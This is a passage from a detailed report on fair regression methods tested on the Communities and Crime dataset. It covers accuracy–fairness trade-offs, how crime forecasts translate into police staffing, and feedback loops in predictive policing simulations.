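With two equal halves, this is δ²/4. Removing the whole gap of 0.22 therefore adds 0.0121 to a squared error of 0.14² = 0.0196, an increase of 62 per cent. The cost grows with the square of the reduction, so the first steps are cheap:

| Share of the gap removed | Increase in squared error | Typical error per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 340 |
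| 10% | 0.6% | 341 |
| 25% | 4% | 347 |
| 50% | 15% | 365 |
| 75% | 35% | 395 |
| 100% | 62% | 433 |

This is an accuracy–fairness frontier for mean parity, assuming ordinary least squares is the best available model. The published results lie close to it. At the gaps Komiyama and Shimao report, the two-stage method had a typical error of 0.18, against a lowest possible error of about 0.17. The error was 0.15 with two inputs excused and 0.14 for the 2013 method with explanatory attributes, both about equal to the minimum. Only the strict 2013 method had an error clearly above its minimum, at 0.20 against about 0.175.

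A better algorithm could therefore improve little on this measure for these groups. Most of the accuracy lost in satisfying the fairness rule is due to the size of the gap in recorded crime rates between the groups, and better inputs would not change that.

### Penalties on pairs of communities

Equal averages ignore how much crime each town recorded. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* instead compares pairs of communities, one from each group, and gives most weight to pairs with similar recorded crime. It defines two penalties. The individual penalty is

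(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

and the group penalty is

[(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))]²

Both sums run over all pairs with town i in one group and town j in the other, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The weight d(yᵢ, yⱼ) is exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²), where yᵢ and yⱼ are the towns' recorded crime rates in standard deviations. The weight is 1 for two towns with the same rate, 0.37 for towns one standard deviation apart and 0.02 for towns two apart.

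The group penalty averages the differences between predictions and then squares the result, while the individual penalty squares each difference before averaging. Suppose there are two pairs of towns, each with one town from each group, and the towns in each pair recorded the same crime rate. In one pair, the model predicts 200 more crimes per 100,000 people for the town in the first group. In the other, it predicts 200 more for the town in the second group. The group penalty is zero because the differences cancel. The individual penalty is 40,000 because squaring makes both differences positive.

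Training minimises the squared error plus λ times one of the penalties, with a further term that keeps the model's weights small. At λ = 0 the fairness penalty has no effect. As λ grows, the model approaches one that predicts the same rate everywhere, which removes the disparity but makes the predictions useless. Training with many values of λ traces the frontier.

Penalties have different scales on different datasets, so Berk and colleagues also defined a "price of fairness":

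PoF(α) = lowest error with the penalty held to a fraction α of its original value ÷ lowest error with no limit

A price of 1.2 at α = 0.5, for instance, means that halving the penalty raises the squared error by 20 per cent. On Communities and Crime, the price rose steadily as the limit tightened, at a similar pace for both penalties. Under the individual penalty, each further gain in fairness added roughly the same amount of error. On two of the other five datasets, which concern reoffending and credit card default, the individual penalty could be reduced up to a point with almost no increase in error, after which the error rose sharply.

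The ratio of the fair model's mean squared error to the unconstrained model's has a maximum, because a model that predicts the average everywhere satisfies any fairness limit. With the errors from Komiyama and Shimao's comparison, that maximum would be 0.23² ÷ 0.14² ≈ 2.7. Under mean parity, the added error does not depend on how good the model is, so the ratio rises when the original model improves. If a better model halved the original error, closing the same gap would more than double the error instead of raising it by 62 per cent, even though the fair model had not become worse.

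Training a separate model for each group barely improved the frontier on nearly all datasets. Berk and colleagues infer that the academic debate over letting models use race or sex directly is less important than people expected, at least for linear and logistic regression. The evidence is thin for Communities and Crime because the smaller group has only 227 communities and may reflect incomes by race instead of population shares. The penalty also used only 454 randomly chosen pairs of communities out of about 401,000, although Berk and colleagues found that adding pairs did not substantially change the curves.

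### Parity as a series of ordinary regressions

Agarwal and colleagues set a limit on disparity instead of a penalty, and they applied it to the whole distribution of predictions. For each group a and each threshold z, their rule is

|P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) − P(f(X) ≥ z)| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.05, if 20 per cent of all towns get a prediction above some threshold, between 15 and 25 per cent of the towns in each group must also get one above it. This was checked at 40 thresholds, spaced about 60 crimes per 100,000 people apart on this dataset.

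The algorithm treats the task as a game between two players. In each round, one player finds the thresholds at which the groups differ by more than ε and puts more weight on them. The other player trains an ordinary model on targets adjusted for those weights. After many rounds, the method returns a mixture of all the trained models and picks one at random for each prediction. Its main attraction is that any standard regression software can do the training.

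The random choice would be awkward for setting police budgets because two towns with identical data could get different predictions, and a town's prediction could change if an official ran the program again. Averaging the models would remove the randomness, but the averaged predictions might not satisfy the fairness limit.

Agarwal and colleagues trained models on half of the communities and tested them on the other half. Their method reduced disparity without much loss of accuracy on two other datasets, adult incomes and law school grades, but the loss was more substantial on Communities and Crime. It still did better there than an earlier method that only makes predictions uncorrelated with race. They showed only linear models for this dataset because tree ensembles, which are more flexible, badly overfitted the small datasets.

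Agarwal and colleagues treat a large loss as a reason to check the data, but it is not itself a sign of bad data. By the calculation above, enforcing parity causes a large loss when the recorded gap is wide, even if every record is correct.

### The least disparity among nearly best models

The methods so far fix a level of disparity and look for the lowest error. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, turned the problem round. They fix how much error a user will tolerate and look for the model with the least disparity:

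minimise |disparity(f)| subject to loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(benchmark)

The idea rests on what statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still make different predictions for particular cases, so some may be fairer than others. Searching for a fairer one could matter in court, because under US law an organisation whose practice disadvantages one group may have to show a business necessity for it. That defence is hard to sustain if a less unequal model performs just as well.

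On Communities and Crime, the benchmark was the most accurate linear regression, and disparity was the gap in average predictions between majority-white communities and the rest. Coston and colleagues trained on half the data and tested on the other half:

| Extra training error allowed | Test loss | Gap in average prediction | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (benchmark) | 0.0101 | 0.339 | – |
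| 1% | 0.0103 | 0.299 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.0105 | 0.286 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.0108 | 0.266 | 22% |

So the trade-off is not forced at the margin. A developer who simply takes the most accurate model accepts about an eighth more disparity than necessary, in return for an improvement too small to notice. The standard error of each test loss is 0.0007 or 0.0008, as large as the biggest difference in the column. (Coston and colleagues tested all four models on the same communities, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests.)

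Larger reductions in the gap do seem to require a less accurate model. With 10 per cent more training error, nearly four-fifths of the gap remained, or about 650 crimes per 100,000. This fits the quadratic frontier, on which small reductions add almost no error but full parity adds appreciably more. An auditor could fairly ask why a government had not made the first 12 per cent reduction, but the same results would not support a claim that the averages could be made equal without adding error.

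### Groups that look fair one attribute at a time

All of these experiments enforce fairness across a single division of the communities into groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, showed why that may not be enough. If a population is split evenly by race and, independently, by gender, a classifier can select all the black men and white women and no one else. It passes any test on race alone or gender alone, because it selects half of each race and half of each gender, even though it selects every black man and no black women.

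Any imperfect model is unfair to the set of cases it gets wrong, so it can't be fair to every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore tested only subgroups that a simple rule can define. The rule multiplies each protected attribute by a weight, adds up the results and includes every community whose total is above a cut-off. With 18 race-related attributes from Communities and Crime, this still covers a very large number of subgroups, such as towns with many Hispanic residents, few Asian residents and low black incomes.

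They predicted a yes-or-no label, with the top 30 per cent of communities counted as high-crime. Unfairness concerns false positives, which here are lower-crime communities that the model labels high-crime:

unfairness of subgroup g = P(g and lower-crime) × |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate in g|

Unfairness is the difference in false-positive rates multiplied by the subgroup's share of the data, which keeps a handful of towns from dominating the result. An unfairness of 0.026 could mean a 26-percentage-point difference for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the data.

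Training is again a game between an auditor, which searches for the subgroup with the greatest unfairness, and a learner, which retrains the model with a penalty for that subgroup and all those found before. On this dataset, most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. The best trade-offs ranged from an error rate of about 12 per cent with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error rate of about 21 per cent with no unfairness. Labelling every community lower-crime would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so eliminating subgroup unfairness halved the model's advantage over that trivial rule.

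Intermediate levels of fairness gave a better trade-off with accuracy. In the follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) cut unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rate rose from 12 to 16 per cent, or about 80 more misclassified communities out of 1,994. They also trained models to be fair on each of the 18 attributes separately, then checked how fairly those models treated subgroups. The models became fairer to subgroups too, but fell further behind models trained for subgroup fairness as the fairness requirement tightened. But on law school data, making models fair on single attributes was almost enough to make them fair to subgroups as well, so the problem depends on the dataset.

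A perfect classifier would satisfy this rule because it has no false positives in any subgroup, so better inputs could in principle remove both the error and the unfairness. The loss of accuracy that Kearns and colleagues measured therefore reflects how poorly census data predict crime. Parity would reduce accuracy however good the data became, because equal averages conflict with the records.

The researchers trained and evaluated their models on the same communities because they wanted to study the algorithm's behaviour, not its performance on new data. The dataset has 122 inputs and fewer than 2,000 rows, so both error and unfairness would probably be worse on new communities.

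The other weakness is in a check that used only two protected attributes, the white and black shares of the population. With so few attributes, Kearns and colleagues could calculate the unfairness of 400 subgroups directly instead of relying on the auditor. Before any correction, 61 per cent of the subgroups had an unfairness above 0.02, and after 1,301 rounds none exceeded 0.0028. But they report that the uncorrected model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly black ones. This is the opposite of what Steinberg and colleagues found with a linear model, and it is surprising in a dataset where violent crime rises so steeply with the black share. A reversed sign in the write-up would explain it. Such an error would not affect the reduction in unfairness, but the paper is poor evidence about which communities an ordinary classifier wrongly labels as violent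 more often.

### Continuous profiles and parity in the tail

Newer work drops the division into groups or asks for parity in only part of the distribution. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) does the former. It describes each community by ten measures of race, age and immigration, and penalises the variance of the average prediction across those profiles:

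disparity = Var(E[f(X) | A])

where A is the full ten-number profile. If towns with different profiles get the same prediction on average, the disparity is zero, however widely predictions vary among towns with the same profile.

Almost no two towns share a profile, so the method cannot average the predictions for each profile directly. Instead, it trains a second neural network to estimate the average from the profile. It then adjusts the main network to reduce both the prediction error and the variation in those estimates, updates the second network, and repeats. One version calculates the adjustment from a formula, and the other tracks how the second network would respond over several training steps.

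In the experiment on Communities and Crime, both versions and a 2017 method were among the best across most of the range of disparity. The 2017 method penalises statistical dependence between predictions and profile and needs no second network. A simpler penalty on linear correlation reached the lowest disparity of all, but it reduced accuracy much more. When the limit on disparity was loose, all the methods had similar errors.

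On this dataset, nine years of development have not produced a clear improvement over the older dependence penalty. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the new methods, which learned to predict crime from 600 communities while the others used 1,200. The new methods did better on 21 other datasets with artificially chosen protected attributes, where the step-tracking version most often had the lowest error at each level of disparity.

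Four of the ten protected measures describe age. Young people commit more violence than old people almost everywhere, and few would call it unfair for a forecast to reflect that. Part of the accuracy loss therefore comes from ignoring an age difference that a planner would probably want to keep, and the curves do not separate this part from the loss due to protecting race.

Two other papers from 2026, *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* and *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, reduce the loss of accuracy by requiring parity in only part of the distribution. The part relevant to police staffing is the top, where the racial difference in this dataset is most extreme. Of the 122 communities above 0.7 on the crime scale, 115 are in the half with more black residents and seven are in the other half. A perfectly accurate model would place the same 122 above 0.7,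 but parity would require about 60 from each half. More than 50 communities with very high recorded crime would then be predicted to fall below 0.7, and as many with less recorded crime would be predicted to be above it.

### Why the results do not form a ranking

It is tempting to line up these experiments and pick a winner. The table shows why that would be a mistake.

| Source | Groups | Evaluation | Measure of disparity | Measure of error |
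|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komiyama and Shimao | Two halves, by black share | Ten-fold cross-validation | Gap in averages | Root mean squared error |
| *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* | 227 and 1,767 communities | Ten-fold cross-validation | Weighted differences between pairs | Ratio of squared errors |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Majority white or not | 997 test communities | Largest gap between distributions | Squared error above the lowest baseline |
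| Coston and colleagues | Majority white or not | 997 test communities | Gap in averages | Squared error |
| Kearns and colleagues | Subgroups from 18 attributes | Same communities as training | False-positive gap times subgroup size | Share misclassified |
| *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* | Ten continuous measures | 397 test communities, five splits | Variance of average prediction | Squared error, standardised |

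Two of these papers report different gaps between groups for ordinary linear models, mainly because they draw the line between the groups differently. The gap is 0.22 for Komiyama and Shimao's model and 0.34 for Coston and colleagues'. The two models are probably about equally accurate. If Coston and colleagues' loss is half the squared error, as Agarwal and colleagues define it, their model's typical error is 0.14, the same as Komiyama and Shimao's. Someone who compared the gaps without checking the groups would conclude that one model was about 50% more unfair than the other.

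The inputs also differ. The ten-measure experiment trained on 72 inputs that excluded race, while Kearns and colleagues used all 122, including race. Leaving out race already lowers a model's accuracy somewhat before any fairness rule is applied, so its frontier starts at a different point.

Even within one paper, small differences between methods may be noise. In ten-fold cross-validation, each test part has about 199 communities, and a group of 227 would have about 23 communities in each part. If crime in that group varies as much as in the whole dataset, chance would shift the average of those 23 by roughly 115 crimes per 100,000. Repeating the test over all ten parts reduces this noise, but the results for the group still rest on only 227 communities.

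A test set of 397 communities would contain about 24 above 0.7 on the crime scale, the towns that matter most for staffing. Only one or two of those would be in the half with fewer black residents, too few to show whether a method treats violent, mostly white towns properly. Yet unequal accuracy for violent towns is the concern that Berk and colleagues raised about police allocation. Repeated splits show how much the results depend on which towns are in the test set, but they don't add violent towns to the dataset.

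A fair comparison of the methods would define the groups using the original percentages, use the same inputs and data splits for every method, and test each method on every measure of disparity. Until someone does that, comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

### Error against the records, not against crime

These experiments measure error against the recorded crime rate. If the records exaggerate the racial gap, a model that corrects the exaggeration will look less accurate.

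The recorded averages for the two halves of the dataset differ by about 530 crimes per 100,000. If the true difference were 430, an ordinary model would still reproduce the 530. Narrowing the model's gap by 100, in the way that adds the least error, would increase the squared error measured against the records by 100²/4 = 2,500. Measured against the true rates, the same change would reduce the squared error by 2,500, assuming that the overall average is right. The published frontier would therefore show a loss of accuracy when the predictions had become more accurate. If the records understated the gap, moving toward parity would increase the true error by more than the measured error.

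Differences in how often victims' cases reach the police would account for only about 20 of the 530. The larger unknown is how assaults are classified. Even a moderate difference in classification between the two halves could mean that partial parity requires a smaller or larger loss of accuracy than the frontiers suggest. Rerunning the experiments with robbery as the target would narrow this uncertainty.

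## How crime predictions become police numbers

Every error counts in the same way on an accuracy–fairness frontier, but an error affects residents only through what a government does with the prediction. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* warns that a model used to allocate police might work much better for violent white communities than for violent nonwhite ones, but the warning does not specify whether the model would predict too much crime or too little. Residents of a violent nonwhite town get too little protection if the model predicts too little crime there, while residents of a peaceful one get patrols, stops and searches that the danger does not justify if it predicts too much.

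### Which towns get the wrong number

An ordinary model makes both errors. The calibrated model in the earlier example explains 60 per cent of the variation within each half of the dataset. Recorded rates average about 850 in the half with more black residents and 320 in the other. To equalise the model's average predictions for the two halves with the least loss of accuracy, we subtract 265 from every prediction in the first half and add 265 to every prediction in the second. The table shows the average prediction for a peaceful town and a violent town in each half, before and after that change.

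| Recorded rate | Half of the dataset | Ordinary model | Equal averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | More black residents | 460 | 195 |
| 200 | Fewer black residents | 248 | 513 |
| 1,200 | More black residents | 1,060 | 795 |
| 1,200 | Fewer black residents | 848 | 1,113 |

The ordinary model overestimates crime most in peaceful towns with more black residents, by 260. Among violent towns, its predictions are more accurate in the half with more black residents than in the other half, where they are 352 too low. Mean parity, which makes the average prediction equal in both halves, reverses this pattern. Its predictions are 405 too low for violent towns with more black residents, but only 87 too low for violent towns in the other half. On these figures, mean parity produces the failure that Berk and colleagues warned about. The calculation is rough because it assumes a straight-line relationship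 and because some of the towns were having an unusually quiet or violent year.

### Who gains from a low prediction

Calling an overestimate harmful assumes that a town is better off with a lower prediction. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, write such assumptions out as formulas. They start from equality of opportunity, the principle in political philosophy that people's prospects should depend on what they are morally accountable for and not on circumstances such as race. The advantage that someone gets from a model is

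u = a − d

where a is the benefit they actually receive and d is the benefit they would receive if only the things they are accountable for counted. A fair model gives people with the same d the same chances of each level of u, whatever their race.

Heidari and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no predictions, several fairness rules are versions of this principle with different choices of a and d. Statistical parity treats everyone as equally deserving. Separation treats people as equally deserving if they have the same actual outcome, and a rule related to calibration does so if they have the same prediction. They conclude that the mathematical conflicts between the rules reflect different moral assumptions, and that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting. None of them fits a town well, since few residents can do much about its crime rate.

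Their example uses Communities and Crime, with one group for communities where black, Hispanic and Asian residents together exceed 50 per cent. They rescale the crime rate to run from 0 to 1 and flip it, so that a high y means little recorded crime and a high ŷ means little predicted crime. The advantage for each kind of community is then:

u = 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ, if most residents are white

u = 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y, if most are not

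If a mostly nonwhite community has a recorded crime rate of 0.6 (y = 0.4), an accurate prediction gives it an advantage of 1.88, and a prediction of half as much crime raises that to 2.84. The second formula gives a higher advantage for a lower crime prediction at every level of actual crime. For a mostly white community with the same crime rate, the same underestimate lowers the advantage slightly, from 0.88 to 0.79, because the first formula subtracts more when the prediction is favourable.

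They then trained a linear model to maximise the average advantage of the worse-off group, subject to a limit on prediction error. Loosening the limit raised that group's advantage but widened the gap in errors between the groups. An existing method that controls the errors closed the gap quickly but left the disadvantaged group with a much lower average advantage. Heidari and colleagues call this potentially "devastating" for the group's welfare. But they say they made up the formulas for illustration, hypothesising that crime predictions affect police resources, property values and business investment.

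The result depends on whether a lower prediction helps or harms a town. If it mainly attracts shops and raises house prices, residents may well gain, though tenants perhaps less than owners. If more officers go where predicted crime is higher, and they reduce violence, a model trained on these formulas would take protection away from nonwhite towns, up to the limit on error. Reversing the signs on the prediction terms would make the same procedure raise predictions instead. If a town benefited most when its police numbers matched its needs, the best prediction would be the accurate one. A single published forecast could also have several of these effects at once, such as attracting a supermarket to a town that loses a patrol car.

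### Sharing out 100 officers

A simple staffing rule gives each town a share of the officers equal to its share of predicted crimes:

officers in town i = total officers × (populationᵢ × predicted rateᵢ) ÷ Σ (populationⱼ × predicted rateⱼ)

where the sum covers all towns. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, set the same goal for areas within a city: an area with a given percentage of the crime should get that percentage of the police. Their reason is that if a city had exactly enough officers to stop all its crime, this division would stop all of it.

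Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented towns from the discussion of fairness rules, each have 50,000 residents and share 100 officers. Alder has more black residents than Birch.

| | True rates (Alder, Birch) | Predicted rates | Officers | Officers per 100 violent crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal crime, accurate predictions | 600, 600 | 600, 600 | 50, 50 | 16.7, 16.7 |
| Alder over-predicted by 20% | 600, 600 | 720, 600 | 54.5, 45.5 | 18.2, 15.2 |
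| Unequal crime, accurate predictions | 800, 400 | 800, 400 | 66.7, 33.3 | 16.7, 16.7 |
| Unequal crime, parity imposed | 800, 400 | 600, 600 | 50, 50 | 12.5, 25.0 |

When the model overestimates crime in Alder, Birch loses four or five officers even though its own prediction is correct. The 20 per cent error changes each town's staffing by only 9 per cent, because it also raises the predicted total. In a pool of 100 equal towns, Alder would gain almost the full 20 per cent and each of the others would lose about 0.2 per cent, too little to notice. Overestimating crime in every town by 20 per cent would not change the allocation. Percentage errors therefore affect staffing only when they differ between towns, and an overall measure such as mean squared error does not capture this.

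Under parity, Alder loses a quarter of its officers and Birch ends up with twice as many officers per crime as Alder, although neither town's records contain a mistake. The transfer would be larger on the real data. If the two halves of the dataset had equal populations, the half with more black residents would get 73 per cent of officers under accurate predictions and 50 per cent under equal average predictions.

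The proportional rule is one of several a government could choose. Violent crime is only part of police work, and if an extra officer prevented more violence in Birch than in Alder, a government that wanted the least crime overall would give Birch more than its proportional share.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Officers find crimes that nobody reports, so the number of officers assigned to an area this year can change next year's crime data. If the extra records raise the next prediction and the police assign more officers in response, a feedback loop starts.

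The best-known demonstration is *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which studied drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely nonwhite, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the areas outside them.

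Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, on the Oakland drug records for each day of 2011. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of past crimes, but not race. It treats crimes like earthquakes, so each one temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. Police following it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. Lum and Isaac write that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime". In this test, the algorithm reproduced the geography of past arrests without any feedback loop.

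To add the feedback loop, they raised the number of observed crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and everywhere else then grew wider than in a run without the extra crimes.

The 20 per cent figure is an assumption. People may also use or buy drugs away from home, which would make estimates based on residence misleading. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the authors' organisation, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It adds that the loop does not depend on those estimates, because the extra crimes discovered would make even representative data unrepresentative. That is correct, but it shows only that a loop follows if patrols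 add records. The size of the effect depends on how many records they add.

### An urn with two colours of ball

Ensign and colleagues modelled the loop mathematically. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is both the current estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

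The assumptions favor the software. The officer is unprejudiced, works equally hard in both areas, and finds crime at its true rate in each. At first, all data come from patrols, and the system keeps only a count of crimes.

Even so, the system does not learn the truth. If the areas have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If the daily chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the officer eventually goes only to B, whose correct share is 52 per cent. The reason is that the chance of adding a ball for an area is

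(share of patrols in the area) × (crime rate in the area)

so the system counts the patrols as well as the crime. An area with 90 per cent of patrols and a 10 per cent crime rate adds a ball on 9 per cent of days. The other area, with slightly more crime, adds one on about 1 per cent.

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7, but estimated drug use was only about one and a half times as high in the top area. In a split of police between the two, the top area's correct share was 61.0 per cent. In a split with the second-highest area, it was 56.7 per cent. When the simulations used only patrol data, the top area's share rose to 100 per cent in both cases.

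Their correction is to discard some of what patrols find. If police spend 90 per cent of their days in A, the system drops 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. With a share p of patrols in A, and true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chances of adding a ball become

for A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

for B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both lines, so new balls arrive in proportion to true crime. Survey statisticians use the same idea when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. A department could apply the filter to the data going into PredPol without changing the software. In 300 simulated years, PredPol's shares fluctuated wildly without the filter and stayed noisy but near the correct values with it. The filter removes the effect of where officers go, but it cannot fix records that are wrong because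 officers look harder in one area or because residents there report less.

### When victims report the crime

Developers reply that their systems do not use data from patrols. PredPol has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a competing product, have said that their crime data come from victims' reports. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes both replies, as well as the objection that patrols may deter crime, which would lower the next prediction instead of raising it.

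Ensign and colleagues also added reports from residents to the urn. These arrive from both areas every day, wherever the officer is. They conclude that reports weaken the loop but cannot remove it. The size of what remains follows from their model. With weight w_d on crimes that the officer discovers and w_r on crimes that residents report, A's long-run share of patrols, x, is the solution of

x = λ_A(w_d x + w_r) ÷ [λ_A(w_d x + w_r) + λ_B(w_d(1 − x) + w_r)]

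The table gives the resulting share for B, the area with more crime, for two differences in crime and several mixes of data.

| Source of the records | Crime rates of 10% and 11% | B has twice as much crime |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols only | 100% | 100% |
| Patrols and residents, equal weights | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| About 4% of records from patrols | 52.5% | 67.3% |
| Residents only (correct share) | 52.4% | 66.7% |

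The 4 per cent row matches Hart and Rennison's figure for the share of known serious violence that police discover themselves. A 2024 paper, *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*, gives similar figures for reported crime in general, with about 6 per cent coming from police at the scene and about 80 per cent from victims or witnesses. Because so few records come from patrols, the loop moves less than 1 per cent of officers. The reply therefore holds for serious violence if residents of both areas report the same share of crime.

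Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across 19 districts. Each day, a model like PredPol's chose the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the most predicted crime. Patrols had no effect on the data, so there was no feedback loop.

The model predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district when it was trained on all crimes, but training it only on reported crimes shifted hot spots towards districts where people report more. It then predicted 20.4 per cent of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, which has the lowest reporting rate, and 126.1 per cent in Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims report. A cell in one low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model selected it. Dividing the predictions by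 each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number but often selected the wrong cells, because reporting also varies by chance within a district.

Some residents therefore got too many police and others too few, even though the data included no arrests. The reporting gaps in Bogotá are much wider than the gap between black and white victims in the United States, so the errors there don't show how large the errors between American racial groups would be. But the US figures are national averages, and individual towns could differ far more.

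Changes in reporting could also create a feedback loop. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research finding that people report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. If heavy patrols damaged that trust, victims would report less, predicted crime would fall and the area would be assigned fewer officers, whether or not the violence had stopped. If more officers made reporting easier, predicted crime would rise and the area would be assigned still more officers. None of these simulations includes either effect.

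### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Later studies simulated the feedback loop with real city data. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with conventional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight settings, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered and whether residents reported any. Each day's forecast used only the crimes that officers had detected or residents had reported.

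PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. In five of them it also had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods. But its allocation across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, often faster than under the conventional methods, so its advantage might not last. The comparison matters because a department that gives up forecasting software must still decide where to send officers, probably using the same records.

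PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but when it used all recorded crime, it moved them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Aggravated assault makes up most of the target in Communities and Crime, so the result for aggravated assault is closer to the use that Berk and colleagues had in mind.

The simulation probably exaggerates the loop, because it gives each officer in a neighbourhood a 50 per cent chance of detecting any crime there. Four officers would detect 94 per cent of crimes, whereas real police come across very little serious violence themselves. Semsar and colleagues also treat the city's crime records as complete, apply one reporting rate everywhere and assume that patrols do not prevent crime. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates how the fairness of automated systems changes over long periods, likewise makes incidents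 near predicted hot spots more likely to be discovered.

Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, used a generative model to place 60 officers in Baltimore and Chicago in patterns that imitated the locations of past crimes. They compared the chance of detection for crimes involving black and white residents, assigning race based on the neighbourhood's racial make-up. When only patrols detected crime, the average ratio in Baltimore was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019. When residents reported crime, the yearly averages for both cities stayed between 0.61 and 1.22.

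The figure of 15,714 comes from dividing by detection rates close to zero. The average difference that year was only 1.6 percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, the same year with the same number of officers and patrol radius gives a ratio of about 0.08, and another run gives 0.51, so chance in where officers were placed may explain much of the variation. The system also learns from each month's actual incidents rather than from what patrols detected, so it has no feedback loop. The steadier results with residents' reports are plausible, but the paper is poor evidence about which group a real system would over-police.

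### Towns are not patrol beats

All of these simulations divide one police force within one city. Communities and Crime covers separate towns, most of which pay for their own police. If each council hires from its own taxes, an overestimate for Alder might persuade its council to hire more officers at its residents' expense, but it would not take officers from Birch. The 100-officer example applies when towns share a budget, such as a state or federal grant for hiring police.

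The two kinds of model also respond differently to new records. PredPol's inputs are recent incidents, so a drug arrest on Monday can raise the forecast for the same block on Tuesday. A model trained on Communities and Crime predicts from income, housing, family structure and race. Extra recorded crime in Alder changes none of these inputs. It can affect Alder's prediction only when someone retrains the model on new crime figures, and Alder is then one of about 2,000 rows. Ensign and colleagues state that their urn model does not cover systems that use demographic information, so their runaway result does not apply here.

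A slower loop is still possible if the model is retrained. Suppose towns with many boarded-up homes receive extra officers, and those officers record more crime. The retrained model would put more weight on boarded-up homes and raise its predictions for every town that has them, including towns that received no extra officers. For violence the effect should be small. If officers discover 4 per cent of recorded violence themselves, and a 20 per cent overestimate brings 20 per cent more officers and 20 per cent more discoveries, the recorded rate would rise by 0.8 per cent, from 600 to about 605. Even if the next prediction also rose by 0.8 per cent, the following round would add only about 0.03 per cent. The increase would be larger if additional officers also changed how a department classifies assaults or how willing residents are to report them.

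The dataset's police columns could link staffing to predictions more directly. In towns with police data, hiring officers changes the model's inputs, and the learned weights determine whether the predicted crime rate then rises or falls. A developer who planned to use the predictions for staffing could avoid this by leaving those columns out.

A census-based model can do lasting harm even without a feedback loop. Housing and family structure change slowly, so if they lead the model to overestimate violence in a peaceful town, it is likely to make the same error every year.

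## What studies of police staffing show

Most American towns decide for themselves how many police officers to hire, so a biased prediction can distort staffing only to the extent that towns hire in response to crime. The harm also depends on what additional officers do. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed estimates of their effects by race, covering 242 large cities over 38 years.

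### How a town arrives at a number

A police department's budget limits how many officers it can employ. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this limit the department's "budgeted strength" in its grant notice *FY 2026 COPS Hiring Program*. A city can set this limit by copying a ratio of officers to residents, setting a minimum number of officers per shift, or measuring workload. The table applies each method to an invented town of 22,800 people, about the median size in Communities and Crime.

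| Method | Calculation | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 196 per 100,000 residents, the dataset's median | 45 |
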